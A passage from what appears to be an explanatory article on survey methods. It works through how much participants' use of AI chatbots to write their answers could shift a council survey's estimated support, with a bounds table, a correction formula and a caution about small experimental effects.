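| 1% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 51.6% | 56.8% |
| 10% | 48.9% | 60.0% |
| 30% | 34.3% | 77.1% |

These limits come on top of the ordinary margin of error. Calculating them requires neither a detector nor knowledge of what the AI answers were. The council can also work out how much AI use could overturn its conclusion. The lowest possible support drops to half when p is 8%, so the majority is safe at the 1% that Sehgal's team found on average, but not at the 9% that Asher's team found in three studies.

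Researchers can narrow the range by asking several chatbots the same question. If the chatbots recommend the garden 90% of the time and wrote 10% of the answers, true support is (0.54 − 0.09) / 0.9 = 50%. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well researchers guess what participants typed into the chatbot.

The same reasoning supports Xu and Malkin's advice to be especially careful with small effects. If AI use is equal in both groups of an experiment, a difference of nine percentage points can be entirely due to AI only if AI wrote at least 9% of the answers. At exactly 9%, it would have to say yes every time in one group and no every time in the other. A difference of one point could disappear if AI wrote just 1% of the answers.
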